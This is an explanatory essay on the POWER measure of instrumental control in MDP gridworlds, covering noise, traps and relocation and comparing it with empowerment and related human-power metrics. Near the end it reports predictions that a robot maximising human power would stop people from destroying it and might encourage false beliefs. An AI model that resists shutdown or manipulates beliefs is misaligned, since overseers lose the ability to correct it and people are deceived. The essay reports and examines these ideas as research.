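A state gains POWER from the states it leads to. With uniform rewards, its POWER is at least (1 − γ)/2 plus γ times the POWER of any state the agent can reach from it in one step with certainty. At γ = 0.99, a state one such step from a state with a POWER of 0.96 must have a POWER of at least 0.955. This is true even if the agent can't reverse the step, so a cell beside the entrance to a large maze has nearly as much POWER as the maze itself. A trap gains no POWER from the maze that leads into it, because the agent can't get back to the maze.

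An absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, is the extreme case, with m = 1 and a POWER of 1/2. An unavoidable absorbing state lowers the POWER of every state before it. A reader asked Harris whether a measure based on options makes babies more powerful than adults, since life is finite and each decision closes off some possibilities. Harris agreed and suggested an experiment in which the agent moves to an inescapable "death" state after a fixed number of turns.

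A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a living agent can collect an average reward of 0.9 per turn, and the death state gives 1/2 on average, like any other state. At γ = 0.99, an agent with 80 turns left has a POWER of 0.72, and one with 40 turns left has 0.63. At γ = 0.9999, both have about 0.50, because nearly all the weight falls on the time after death. Being younger therefore adds little POWER when agents plan very far ahead. It also adds little when they hardly look past the next turn, because both ages have the same choices in the short run.

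Irreversible moves don't always reduce POWER. In an endless tree where each state leads to two new ones and the agent can never go back, every move rules out half of the agent's possible futures. But the tree ahead looks the same from every state, so POWER is the same everywhere. (The original definition assumes a finite number of states, but the averages still make sense here.) POWER falls only when the agent enters a part of the environment where it has less to choose from than before.

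A trap does not lower the POWER of an agent outside it, as long as the agent can walk past without slipping in. Adding a one-way door to a maze, for example, gives the agent one more option, which it can ignore whenever its goal lies elsewhere, so its POWER stays the same or rises.

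## Does noise always reduce an agent's control?

Noise sometimes sends an agent somewhere it didn't intend to go, which makes it unsafe to walk past a trap. Its effect on POWER depends on the kind of noise. Noise that only swaps the chosen move for another move the agent could have chosen can't raise POWER in any cell, but noise can raise POWER considerably if it takes the agent somewhere it couldn't have gone by choice.

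Researchers build disturbances into gridworlds in several ways. In a *slip*, chance replaces the chosen move with another move available in the same cell. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2024), in *Grid World Navigation Task*, describe a grid where the agent moves sideways with 5 per cent probability. A *steady push* shifts the agent in the same direction every time. The documentation for *Gridworld*, a function for creating such environments, lists separate settings for steady and random disturbances. One makes a wind push the agent up by a fixed number of cells, and the other sets the chance that the agent lands in a random neighbouring cell whatever move it chose. *Relocation* moves the agent to a random cell anywhere in the grid. Noise can also *open routes* by allowing transitions that none of the agent's actions could produce.

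Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER covers all these cases because it allows both random and deterministic transitions. But Harris reports no single-agent experiment with noise, and Gladstone AI mentions none in its announcement of POWERplay. The POWER values below are therefore calculated by hand from the definition, with uniformly distributed rewards, not taken from experiments.

### Slips among the available moves

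The slip probability, ε (epsilon), is the chance that a random available move replaces the one the agent chose. The random move may be the same as the chosen one. In the centre of the three-by-three grid, where five moves are available, an agent with ε = 0.4 therefore makes its chosen move 68 per cent of the time. This is the 60 per cent chance that it doesn't slip plus the 8 per cent chance that it slips and the random move matches its choice.

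A very short-sighted agent cares only about the next cell. It aims for the best of the n cells it can reach. With probability 1 − ε it doesn't slip and gets the highest of n rewards, which averages n ÷ (n + 1). With probability ε it gets the reward of a cell that chance picked without regard to its goal, which averages 1/2. As γ approaches 0, its POWER is therefore

POWER = (1 − ε) × n ÷ (n + 1) + ε/2

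| Cell in the 3×3 grid | n | ε = 0 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| Edge | 4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.500 |
| Centre | 5 | 0.833 | 0.700 | 0.500 |

Slips multiply the part of POWER above 1/2 by 1 − ε. The centre's lead over a corner shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.083 to 0.05 at ε = 0.4. The cells keep the same order by POWER as long as they are all equally slippery. If only the centre is slippery, it has less POWER than a corner without slips when its ε exceeds 0.25.

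A published error rate may need converting before it goes into this formula. The 5 per cent error rate in Lehnert and colleagues' grid includes only moves that go astray, whereas ε also includes slips that happen to produce the intended move. For an agent with five moves, a 5 per cent chance of going astray corresponds to an ε of 0.0625.

The formula holds for every γ in a fully connected world, where the agent can stay put or move to any other cell in one step. Every cell offers the same moves with the same risks, so the agent's position doesn't affect what it can do next. The agent aims for the best cell at every step, and every future step has the same expected reward. With nine cells and ε = 0.4, POWER is 0.74, compared with 0.9 without noise.

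In an ordinary grid, the agent's position does affect what it can do next, which makes the effect of slips less obvious. In the three-cell corridor with ε = 0.4, an agent trying to stay in an end cell has only two moves available, so it slips out 20 per cent of the time. In the middle it has three moves and slips out 27 per cent of the time, so an end cell is easier to stay in, though it is harder to reach.

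This matters to a far-sighted agent, which wants to spend as much time as possible in its best cell. An agent that always heads for that cell would spend about 76 per cent of its time there if the cell is at an end of the corridor, and 75 per cent if it is in the middle. The rest of the time, the agent is in cells whose rewards average half the best cell's reward. POWER is therefore at least 0.658 as γ approaches 1.

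Adding a direct move between the two ends makes the corridor a fully connected world of three cells and lowers its POWER slightly, to 0.65. On a dry floor the agent could ignore the extra move, but on a slippery floor it can also slip into taking it. The shortcut saves the agent a step when it crosses the corridor, but it also makes the end cells harder to stay in, and over a long future the second effect is larger.

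### Why slips can't raise POWER

An agent on a dry floor can move with exactly the same probabilities as on the slippery floor described earlier, where the choice "right" worked with probability 0.8. It rolls a ten-sided die before each move, then moves right on eight of the numbers, moves up on one and stays put on one.

If every noisy action is a random mixture of actions available in the same state without noise, a noiseless agent can always collect at least as much expected reward as a noisy one. To prove this, take any goal and the best policy for it in the noisy environment. In each state, the noiseless agent can find the policy's action, draw one of the actions in its mixture with the right probabilities, and carry it out. It then visits every state with the same probabilities as the noisy agent, so it collects the same expected reward.

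The noiseless agent can't be forced to do worse, and it may be able to do better by choosing deliberately, so its optimal value for that goal is at least as high. The starting reward is the same for both agents, so subtracting it and averaging over goals preserves the inequality. Noise of this kind therefore can't raise POWER in any state. The proof works for every planning horizon, and for every reward distribution because the inequality holds for each goal separately.

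An agent with a slip probability of 0.1 can use the same trick to imitate one with a slip probability of 0.4, by deliberately picking a random move a third of the time. So as ε rises from 0 to 1, POWER in each cell can only fall or stay the same, until it reaches its minimum of 1/2.

This result compares one grid with and without noise, so it is consistent with the corridor example, where the two grids had different moves. The proof also assumes that the agent can make every move in the mixture itself. If noise sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell, including diagonal neighbours, an agent that can only move up, down, left and right can't make the same diagonal moves in one step, so the proof doesn't apply.

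Noise also makes it harder to prove which of two states has more POWER by relabelling one state's long-run patterns as the other's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the matching condition in their main theorem hard to satisfy. For example, two rooms might have the same layout but slip probabilities of 0.10 and 0.11. An agent trying to stay in one cell would spend a slightly different share of its time there in each room, so relabelling the cells can't make the patterns match exactly. A researcher can still calculate POWER in both rooms, but can't use symmetry to skip the calculation.

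### A steady push

A steady wind involves no chance, so an agent that knows about it can predict where each move will end. A wind that pushes the agent one extra cell upwards does not reduce the control of a short-sighted agent in the middle of a large open grid, because its five moves still lead to five different cells, all one row higher than before.

With walls, however, the same wind can reduce the agent's options. Suppose it blows over the whole three-by-three grid and, after each move, pushes the agent up one cell unless the agent is already in the top row. From the centre, "up" and "stay" both lead to the top-middle cell, so the agent has four possible next cells instead of five.

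The wind reduces the agent's control more over a long horizon. Moving down only cancels the push, so the agent can never reach a lower row. In the middle row it can hold its current cell by moving down at every step, but once it reaches the top row it must remain there. Over a long horizon, POWER depends on how many cells the agent can still reach and hold.

| Cell | Short-sighted, no wind | Short-sighted, wind | Far-sighted, no wind | Far-sighted, wind |
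|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top corner | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| Top middle | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| Side of the middle row | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Centre | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Bottom corner | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| Bottom middle | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.857 |

In these limits, all nine cells are equally good starting positions for a far-sighted agent without wind, but the middle of the bottom row is best with wind. An agent that starts there can still reach six cells where it can stay. Wind makes some moves irreversible in a grid where the agent could previously undo every move, and an agent that starts furthest upwind still has most of those irreversible moves ahead of it.

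A steady push can also raise POWER. From the centre, moving left in this wind takes the agent diagonally to the top-left corner, which it couldn't reach in one step before. In this grid, that gain is too small to make up for losing the way down. But if the wind carried the agent across a gap it couldn't cross by walking, into a large region on the other side, the agent's POWER would rise.

### Noise that frees a trapped agent

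Suppose none of an agent's actions can move it out of its cell. Its POWER there is 1/2. Now add noise that, with probability ε at each step, moves it to a region of four cells, where it can move freely and without noise but never returns to the first cell.

While the agent is trapped, its actions still make no difference. Once it is free, it can settle in the best of four cells, which gives it a POWER of 4/5. The trapped agent's POWER is a weighted average of the two:

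POWER = 1/2 + 0.3 × γε ÷ (1 − γ + γε)

The 0.3 is the difference between 4/5 and 1/2, and the fraction after it is the discounted share of the agent's future that comes after its release. With ε = 0.1, POWER is 0.527 at γ = 0.5, 0.642 at γ = 0.9 and 0.772 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 4/5 for any ε above zero, however small, because the agent is certain to get out eventually and a sufficiently far-sighted agent gives almost no weight to the time before its release.

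The imitation proof doesn't apply here, because the agent couldn't choose to leave the cell. All the extra POWER comes from choices the agent makes after it leaves. If noise moved it to another inescapable cell, its POWER would remain 1/2. A very short-sighted agent gains nothing in either case, because it cares only about the next cell and can't choose which one that is.

The benefit is smaller if noise can also put the agent back in the trap. Suppose the chances of release and recapture are both 0.1 per step. The agent then spends half its time trapped over the long run, and its POWER approaches 0.635 as γ approaches 1. Without noise, its POWER would be 0.5 in the trap and 0.8 in the free region, so the same noise raises POWER in one cell and lowers it in the others.

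Noise that opens routes can still make an agent perform worse. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to the transition probabilities of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, then rescaled them to sum to one. This allowed transitions that were impossible in the original games. In Pac-Man, learning agents earned more under low noise than under high noise. Pac-Man's scoring never changed, so this is evidence about only one goal, whereas POWER averages over many. An agent in an ordinary Pac-Man maze also has much less to gain from new routes than one in a sealed cell.

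The main finding of Bono and colleagues' experiment was that, in several cases, agents trained in the original game did better when tested in the noisy game than agents trained with the noise. This tended to happen when both groups had explored similar combinations of states and actions. POWER can't show this effect because it assumes that the agent already has the best policy for the noisy environment.

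### Relocation shortens the planning horizon

Suppose that at each step, with probability ε, something picks the agent up and drops it in a random cell. The chances of landing in each cell are the same wherever the agent was and whatever it tried to do. The optimal value of a cell is then its own reward plus two terms:

V*(s) = R(s) + γ(1 − ε) × (value of the best next move) + γε × (average value of a landing cell)

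The last term is the same for every cell and every action, so it can't affect which move is best. Without it, the equation is the one for an agent that is never relocated and has a discount factor of γ(1 − ε), so the agent plans as if that were its own discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.891. Each step's choices have a 10 per cent chance of becoming irrelevant before the next step, so the agent has reason to give less weight to rewards that take a long time to reach.

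The ranking of cells by POWER also becomes the one for a discount factor of 0.891 instead of 0.99. Nearby rewards then count for more relative to distant ones, so in a maze, local junctions become more important relative to the centre. If an immediate reward has a weight of 1, the total weight on all present and future rewards falls from 100 to about 9.

Random relocation also limits how far ahead it is worth planning. As γ approaches 1, the effective discount factor approaches only 1 − ε. In a maze with a 10 per cent chance of relocation at each step, even the most patient agent would plan as if its discount factor were no higher than 0.9. The ranking of cells that Harris found at γ = 0.99 would appear only if the same ranking also held at some discount factor of 0.9 or below.

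In an earlier example, a choice of three final states after a one-step wait gave more POWER than an immediate choice of two when γ was above 2/3. If γ = 0.99 and relocation can happen in every state, this ranking reverses once ε exceeds about 0.327, because the effective discount factor is then below 2/3.

Relocation changes the ranking of cells without widening the gaps between them. In the three-cell corridor without noise, the middle leads the ends by 0.00125 at γ = 0.99 and by 0.0131 at γ = 0.891. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the lead is 0.0011. The agent still values distant rewards, but where it collects most of them depends on later relocations, so its starting cell has little effect on its average reward.

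Mathematicians have long used the link between random interruptions and discounting. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2015) credits Ross with a version for agents that don't discount. Ross showed how to turn the problem into a discounted one when every action in every state has at least some fixed chance of leading to one particular state. Feinberg and Huang require only that the expected time to reach some particular state has an upper limit that holds for every starting state and policy. A connected grid with slips meets this condition because random moves will eventually carry the agent to any cell. However, slips usually leave the agent close to where it was, so the formula γ(1 − ε) doesn't apply to them.

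Conversely, a discount factor can be treated as a chance that the process resets or ends at each step. A proof in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) starts with a discounted problem and adds resets with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the average time to a reset is 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a discount factor as representing random termination that the agent can't influence. At each step, the agent has a 1 − γ chance of entering a final state that gives no reward.

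Relocation and termination with the same probability lead to the same plan, because in both cases the agent's current choices stop mattering once the interruption happens. POWER can still be much higher with relocation, because the agent can start pursuing its goal again afterwards. In a fully connected world of nine cells, with γ = 0.99 and a 10 per cent chance of relocation to a random cell, POWER is 0.86. It falls to 0.533 if the agent instead has the same chance of entering an inescapable death state, whose reward averages 1/2 like any other cell's.

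Relocation can also raise POWER. In the earlier example of a 20-cell maze with a one-way door into a closed room of four cells, a far-sighted agent in the room has a POWER of 0.8. A 1 per cent chance of relocation to a random cell would sometimes let the agent out, which would raise its POWER above 0.8. The same chance of relocation would lower the agent's POWER in the maze, which was 0.96 without it.

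The formula γ(1 − ε) applies when relocation is a permanent part of the world and the agent has to plan for it. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) uses resets only to train the agent, so its results don't contradict the formula. The final policy is the best one for a world without resets. In WindyCliff, a gridworld where a route to the goal runs near a cliff, resetting the agent during learning made it learn faster without changing the policy it eventually reached. Lowering the discount factor didn't speed up learning, and it changed the best policy to favour longer routes further from the cliff.

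### Pits and the price of an extra option

Suppose an agent stands at a one-way gate with four safe cells beyond it. Once through, it can settle in any of the four, so its POWER at the gate approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1. If we add an inescapable pit beyond the gate, and the agent can always avoid it, this limit rises to 5/6, because the agent now has five places to settle and the pit is the best of them for one goal in five.

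Suppose that an attempt to avoid the pit fails with probability δ. If the pit has the highest reward, the agent enters it on purpose, so the risk doesn't reduce its reward. Otherwise, the agent heads for the best safe cell but ends up in the pit with probability δ. When that happens, it loses the difference between the best safe reward and the pit's reward.

To find the average loss, compare an agent that always gets the best of the five rewards with one that always ends up in the pit. The first averages 5/6 and the second 1/2, so the difference is 1/3. When the pit is best, the two get the same reward, so this average already counts a loss of zero for those goals. The POWER of the gate is therefore

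POWER = 5/6 − δ/3

At δ = 0.1 this equals 4/5, the POWER of a gate with no pit. When the risk is lower, the pit increases the agent's POWER, because the extra option adds more than the chance of falling in by accident takes away. A higher risk makes the pit reduce the agent's POWER, which is 1/2 at δ = 1, where the agent always ends up in the pit.

The break-even risk falls quickly as the number of safe cells rises. With k safe cells, it is 2 ÷ (k(k + 1)).

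| Safe cells | POWER with no pit | POWER with an avoidable pit | Break-even δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.022 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.0002 |

An agent with 99 safe cells gains almost nothing from a hundredth place to settle, but an accident would reduce its average reward by nearly half. As an agent's number of good options grows, a smaller risk of an accident is enough to outweigh the benefit of one more option.

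The agent faces the risk at the gate only once, but on a slippery floor it may face it at every step. In a long corridor with a pit at one end and a slip probability of 0.1, an agent trying to hold the cell next to the pit slips in about once every 30 steps, because one of its three moves leads into the pit. An agent five steps away would need roughly five slips in a row in the wrong direction, and the chance of starting such a run on any given step is about one in 24 million.

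For an agent with γ = 0.99, the pit is therefore a serious threat in the nearest cells, which lose POWER, and almost irrelevant further away. A good position is now far from the pit as well as close to possible rewards. But if ε stays fixed and γ approaches 1, even the safest cell's POWER approaches 1/2, because the agent will eventually fall in and POWER depends almost entirely on what happens afterwards.

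*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) used gridworlds to compare agents motivated by new experiences, by information, and by empowerment, a measure of control in bits. It examined the effects of random dynamics and fatal dangers, the combination that makes the pit dangerous, and found that none of the three motivations was best in every environment. The study is about how agents explore, so it doesn't test the POWER calculations here.

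Repeated risks can even give an agent that starts in a prison more control than one that starts in an open room. Suppose a trapped agent has a 1 per cent chance per step of escaping permanently into a region where it can choose freely among four cells. Another agent starts in such a region, but has a 1 per cent chance per step of falling into an inescapable pit that it can't enter on purpose.

| γ | Trapped, may escape | Free, may fall |
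|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0.797 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.772 |
| 0.99 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| 0.999 | 0.773 | 0.527 |
| approaching 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 |

The two agents have equal POWER when γ is 0.99, which is 1 minus the chance of the event. A more short-sighted agent has more POWER in the open room because it can choose its cell now. A more far-sighted agent has more POWER in the prison because its confinement and the other agent's freedom are both temporary.

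## How does POWER compare with other measures of control, and what does it miss?

The simplest measure of an agent's control is the number of states it can reach within some number of steps. Without noise, a one-step count ranks cells the same way as short-sighted POWER, because an agent with n possible next cells has a POWER of n ÷ (n + 1). With noise, the two measures can differ, because the count includes every state the agent might reach, however small the chance and whether or not the agent's choices affect it.

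Suppose an agent has two actions, each leading to one of two states with equal probability, and the actions share no states. The agent can reach four states, but if it is very short-sighted, it can only pick the pair with the higher average reward. The average of two random rewards tends to lie near the middle of the range, so the better of two such averages isn't far above 1/2. The agent's POWER is 37/60, or about 0.617. An agent that can choose between two states with certainty reaches half as many states but has a higher POWER, 2/3.

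### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure that handles noise better. The paper also began with a count, the number of moves open to a player in the board game Othello. Players improved once they noticed the value of this "mobility". But different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results, so counting actions isn't enough.

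Empowerment comes from communication theory. An observer who sees only where the agent ends up can try to work out which action it took. The *mutual information* between action and outcome is how much the observer learns on average, in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, and empowerment is the highest value it can reach when those frequencies are free to vary. Engineers call this the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes. If the agent's actions make no difference to the outcome, the observer learns nothing and empowerment is zero.

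*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Over one step on the three-by-three grid, it is 1.58 bits in a corner, 2 bits at an edge and 2.32 bits in the centre. Short-sighted POWER gives the same ranking. But going from 100 options to 200 adds one bit of empowerment, just as going from two to four does. The same change raises short-sighted POWER only from 0.990 to 0.995, because rewards are capped at 1 and an agent with 100 options can already find one worth nearly that much.

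The three measures disagree about the coin tosses:

| What the agent can do in one step | States reachable | Empowerment | Short-sighted POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two certain states | 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Choose between two coin tosses | 4 | 1 bit | 0.617 |
| Land at random in one of four states | 4 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| Choose among four certain states | 4 | 2 bits | 0.800 |

Empowerment is the same in the first two rows because an observer can infer the action from the outcome equally well in both. Empowerment doesn't reflect the agent's inability to choose which of the two states it got, which matters if the agent wants one in particular.

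Empowerment and POWER differ more when actions can slip. With four possible outcomes and ε = 0.4, an agent gets the outcome it chose 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. These slips reduce its empowerment from 2 bits to about 0.64, or 32 per cent of the original value. By the slip formula, they reduce its POWER from 0.80 to 0.68, so the excess over the floor of 1/2 falls from 0.30 to 0.18, or 60 per cent of the original excess.

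| Slip probability | Share of POWER's excess kept | Share of empowerment kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4% |

Slips lower POWER only on the steps when they happen, because on every other step the agent gets the full benefit of its choice. They lower empowerment on the other steps too, because an observer who finds the agent in some cell can't tell whether it meant to go there. If every slip instead sent the agent to a fifth state that it could reach in no other way, the observer would know exactly when a slip had happened. POWER would still be 0.68, and empowerment would be 1.2 bits, which is 60 per cent of 2. The extra loss of empowerment in the original case therefore comes entirely from slips that can be mistaken for choices.

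Which behaviour is better depends on the purpose. An action that works a fifth of the time is worth a fifth as much to an agent that collects rewards, but much less than that to someone who has to rely on the outcome or infer from it what the agent was doing.

### The end state and the way there

Empowerment is measured over a fixed number of steps, n, whereas POWER uses a discount factor. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and can matter a great deal. For example, an agent at a hub between two cells can step into either, but must then step straight back. Its empowerment is 1 bit when n is odd, because it could end up in either cell, and 0 bits when n is even, because it can only end up at the hub. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as n grows, whereas the agent's POWER approaches 0.583 as the discount factor approaches 1.

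They also point out that the usual calculation of empowerment depends only on the final state. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then settles in one of two homes. In one building, each room leads to its own home. In another, both rooms lead to both homes. In both buildings, the agent can be in either room after one step and in either home after any later step, so empowerment is 1 bit for every n. But only the second building lets the agent choose the better room and the better home independently, which gives it a POWER of 2/3. In the first building, it must choose between two fixed pairs of room and home. Its POWER is then 37/60 at γ = 0.5, where the room and the home have equal weight. This is the same sum as in the coin-toss example, except that the second reward depends on the choice of room instead of chance.

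This objection applies to the common version of empowerment more than to empowerment in general. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed the observer to see the whole sequence of states, and empowerment is then 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second. Turner and colleagues concede that a fix like this might work, but argue that POWER suits MDPs better because it already uses optimal value.

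Empowerment and POWER also differ in whether the agent can react to what it observes. Salge and colleagues calculate empowerment from sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance and carries out without looking. They expected that letting it react would make little difference in most scenarios, but the difference can be large. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in front of one of two panels. On one panel the left button opens home A and the right button opens home B, and on the other the buttons are swapped. If the agent must choose a button before the toss, either choice gives it an even chance of each home, so its two-step empowerment is zero. POWER assumes an optimal policy, which responds to the current state, so the agent can choose its home after seeing the panel, and its POWER approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

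More recent definitions allow for feedback. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines empowerment as the influence of an agent's actions on its later observations, where those actions can depend on what the agent has already seen. It also defines *plasticity* as the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions. An agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, when the environment is treated as a second agent whose actions are the first agent's observations. In poker, the more Alice's bets can influence what Bob does, the more empowered she is and the more plastic he is.

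Abel and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time, so the two can't both be at their maximum. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the lamp flickers at random, so the mouse has a lot to react to but no control. At the other end, the lever fully controls the lamp, so the mouse learns nothing new from the lamp.

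POWER has no counterpart to plasticity. It assumes that the agent responds optimally to its state and measures the value of doing so. Plasticity would also be uninformative in a gridworld without noise. As Abel and colleagues note, every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because nothing it observes could have turned out differently.

### Measuring the power of people

Much recent work applies these measures to humans, often to build assistants that help people without guessing what they want. An assistant that increases someone's empowerment lets them bring about more outcomes, whichever ones they turn out to prefer.

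Channel capacity is hard to calculate in large environments, so researchers use substitutes. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues measured how widely a person's final states would vary if the person acted at random. This takes little computation, but it can't distinguish control from luck. The final states of someone sliding helplessly on ice vary as much as those of someone walking aimlessly over the same area.

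*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a different substitute for empowerment to train language models that help people write code. For each piece of human-written text, it finds the longest continuation whose overall likelihood under a language model stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that continuation and then stop. Predictable text involves little choice, so the assistant writes the boilerplate and leaves the design decisions to the person. Under certain assumptions, the method approximates an upper bound on a continuation's empowerment. However, it measures how freely people vary at a given point, not how much the choice matters to them. A programmer might care a great deal about a line that nearly everybody writes the same way.

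*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures a person's loss of agency by the fall in their empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, cites both empowerment and POWER as related to its test of whether an assistant encourages learning. The test gives the assistant a question, typically from a student, and a request for guidance that doesn't state the answer. Assistants score well if they provide background and support without revealing the answer. The link to either measure is loose, because grading the reply doesn't require calculating anything about the student's future states.

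Heitzig and Potham (2025) present the most developed alternative to POWER in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They measure a person's power as roughly the number of goals the person could reliably reach, where each goal is the set of states in which the person would count it as achieved. For each possible goal, they take the probability that the person would reach it if they had it. They then raise each probability to the power ζ (zeta), add the results, and take the base-2 logarithm.

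They set ζ above 1, preferably to 2, so that reliable outcomes count for more. They explain this with the same comparison as before. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2, which is 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses gives four goals, each with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits. Landing at random in one of four states gives −2 bits. The order is the same as for POWER, but the gaps are much wider.

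*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from axioms, one of which states that shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. It also proves that the new measure is never lower than empowerment in a problem with a single choice, if the person is fully rational, every outcome is a separate goal and ζ = 1. This guarantee no longer holds for people who make mistakes, because the new measure accounts for mistakes and empowerment doesn't.

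Allowing for mistakes changes what counts as a good position. An extra option that an agent can safely ignore never lowers POWER, but having more options makes a fallible person more likely to pick the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham model someone who is e^β times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, where β measures rationality. The best number of options is then about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2 that is about 19, though with that many options the person would get what they wanted only about 53 per cent of the time.

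Heitzig and Potham also predict that a robot built to increase this kind of power would sometimes ask people to confirm their orders. They argue that a robot built to maximise empowerment would have no reason to ask. In their formula, if a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, asking once raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.891 to 0.964. Asking a second time lowers it to 0.958, so the robot should ask only once.

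Some predictions are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because it could then never help them again. It might also encourage people to hold false beliefs about how others behave if true beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. These predictions come from toy models and informal reasoning rather than experiments, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

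### When every detail is a different state

Klyubin and colleagues say that whether two actions have different outcomes for an agent depends on its sensors. Turning a page with the left hand reveals the same text as turning it with the right, but the outcomes differ for an agent that can feel which hand it used. Likewise, an agent that can produce a flash of light and see it gains empowerment, even if the flash is no use to it.

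POWER has a similar problem with states. When each state has an independent reward, every distinction the modeller draws becomes something the agent might care about. For example, a very short-sighted agent that can step into either of two cells has a POWER of 2/3. The modeller could also record whether a lamp in one of the cells is on or off, which doesn't change where the agent can move. If the agent can choose the lamp's setting as it enters, it has three states to choose from and its POWER rises to 3/4. If the lamp flickers at random, the expected reward for choosing that cell is the average of two rewards, and POWER falls to 0.646.

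One critic of Turner's theory considered the extreme case in which a state specifies the position of every atom in the world. Different sequences of actions would then never lead to the same state, because each leaves its own traces. If the agent also has the same number of actions in every state, the future is a tree that branches in the same way from every point, and POWER under independent rewards is equal in all states.

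In the three-by-three grid, suppose the agent has five actions in every cell and leaves a scuff mark whenever it pushes against a wall. In the corner, two of the five actions leave new scuff marks instead of moving the agent to new cells, but they still lead to new states with new rewards. A very short-sighted agent therefore has a POWER of 5/6 in the corner, in the centre, and in a locked cupboard with walls to scuff. POWER could not distinguish a free agent from a prisoner, though it could still distinguish a living agent from a dead one whose actions have no effect.

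Details outside the agent's control lower POWER. If each of two choices leads at random to one of 100 versions of its outcome, the average rewards of the two choices are nearly the same, and short-sighted POWER is only about 0.516. With enough such details, POWER approaches the floor, even if the agent fully controls everything a person would care about.

The critic argued that this doesn't take a perverse model, only a complex enough state, but accepted that POWER with independent rewards may match ordinary intuitions in many gridworlds. That concession seems right, because a gridworld's state records only the agent's cell, so different routes to the same cell lead to the same state.

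A researcher can respond by changing the reward distribution. The definition of POWER doesn't require rewards to be independent across states, so states that differ only in ways nobody would care about can have the same reward. In the grid with scuff marks, if the reward depends only on the agent's cell, POWER returns to its original value in every cell. For a very short-sighted agent, that is 0.75 in a corner and 0.833 in the centre. Heitzig and Potham define goals as sets of states for a similar reason. They note that goals tied to single states would work badly when somebody refines the model of the world.

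With structured rewards, the modeller must decide which features matter, and that decision can determine the answer. In an extreme case described by Turner and colleagues, the distribution contains only the goal of being shut down, so the shutdown state has the highest POWER. They respond partly with theorems that compare two states across many reward distributions at once, but anyone calculating a particular POWER value must still choose a distribution. Structured rewards let POWER reflect what people mean by control, but only if the modeller builds in some of that meaning, which the independence assumption had avoided.

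### The world as a single object

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related objection in an otherwise favourable review of Turner's work. An ordinary MDP treats the whole state of the world as one object with no parts. Suppose a nine-cell grid contains a key. The model has two states for each cell, one where the agent has the key and one where it doesn't, making 18 in total. POWER may well be higher in the nine states with the key, but the model doesn't represent the key itself as the reason.

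Wentworth's example is a strategy game in which players create, move and destroy units and buildings. The game has an enormous number of possible states, but over a long period mostly a few resource totals matter, because creating or replacing anything uses up resources. He suggested that, more generally, only a handful of the things an agent can affect nearby have any influence far away, so agents with distant goals will compete for the same handful. To represent this, he would replace the single state with a network of variables that each depend directly on only a few others, and add the agent's decisions to the network. The cause of instrumental convergence would then be a feature of the world that can be described without mentioning agents.

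Turner agreed with most of this. He called POWER the right starting point, but said it needs a companion theory of which features of an environment make goals converge. He also defended results that ignore internal structure by comparing them to theorems in algebra that constrain the structure of a group, a kind of mathematical object, given only its size. Such theorems are useful even when the group's structure can't be examined directly. He qualified Wentworth's picture by adding that an agent will want to control the few variables that affect distant things only if it cares about those things, and some goals don't depend on large parts of the world.

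POWER needs only the states and the moves between them, and gives a number for each state. Wentworth's version would need a description of the world's parts, but would also explain why the number is high. He expected the two to agree, but this is still only a hope because his review proposed the theory without working it out.

### Three hard cases

Under Harris's post, a commenter tested POWER on three cases where options and power seem to come apart.

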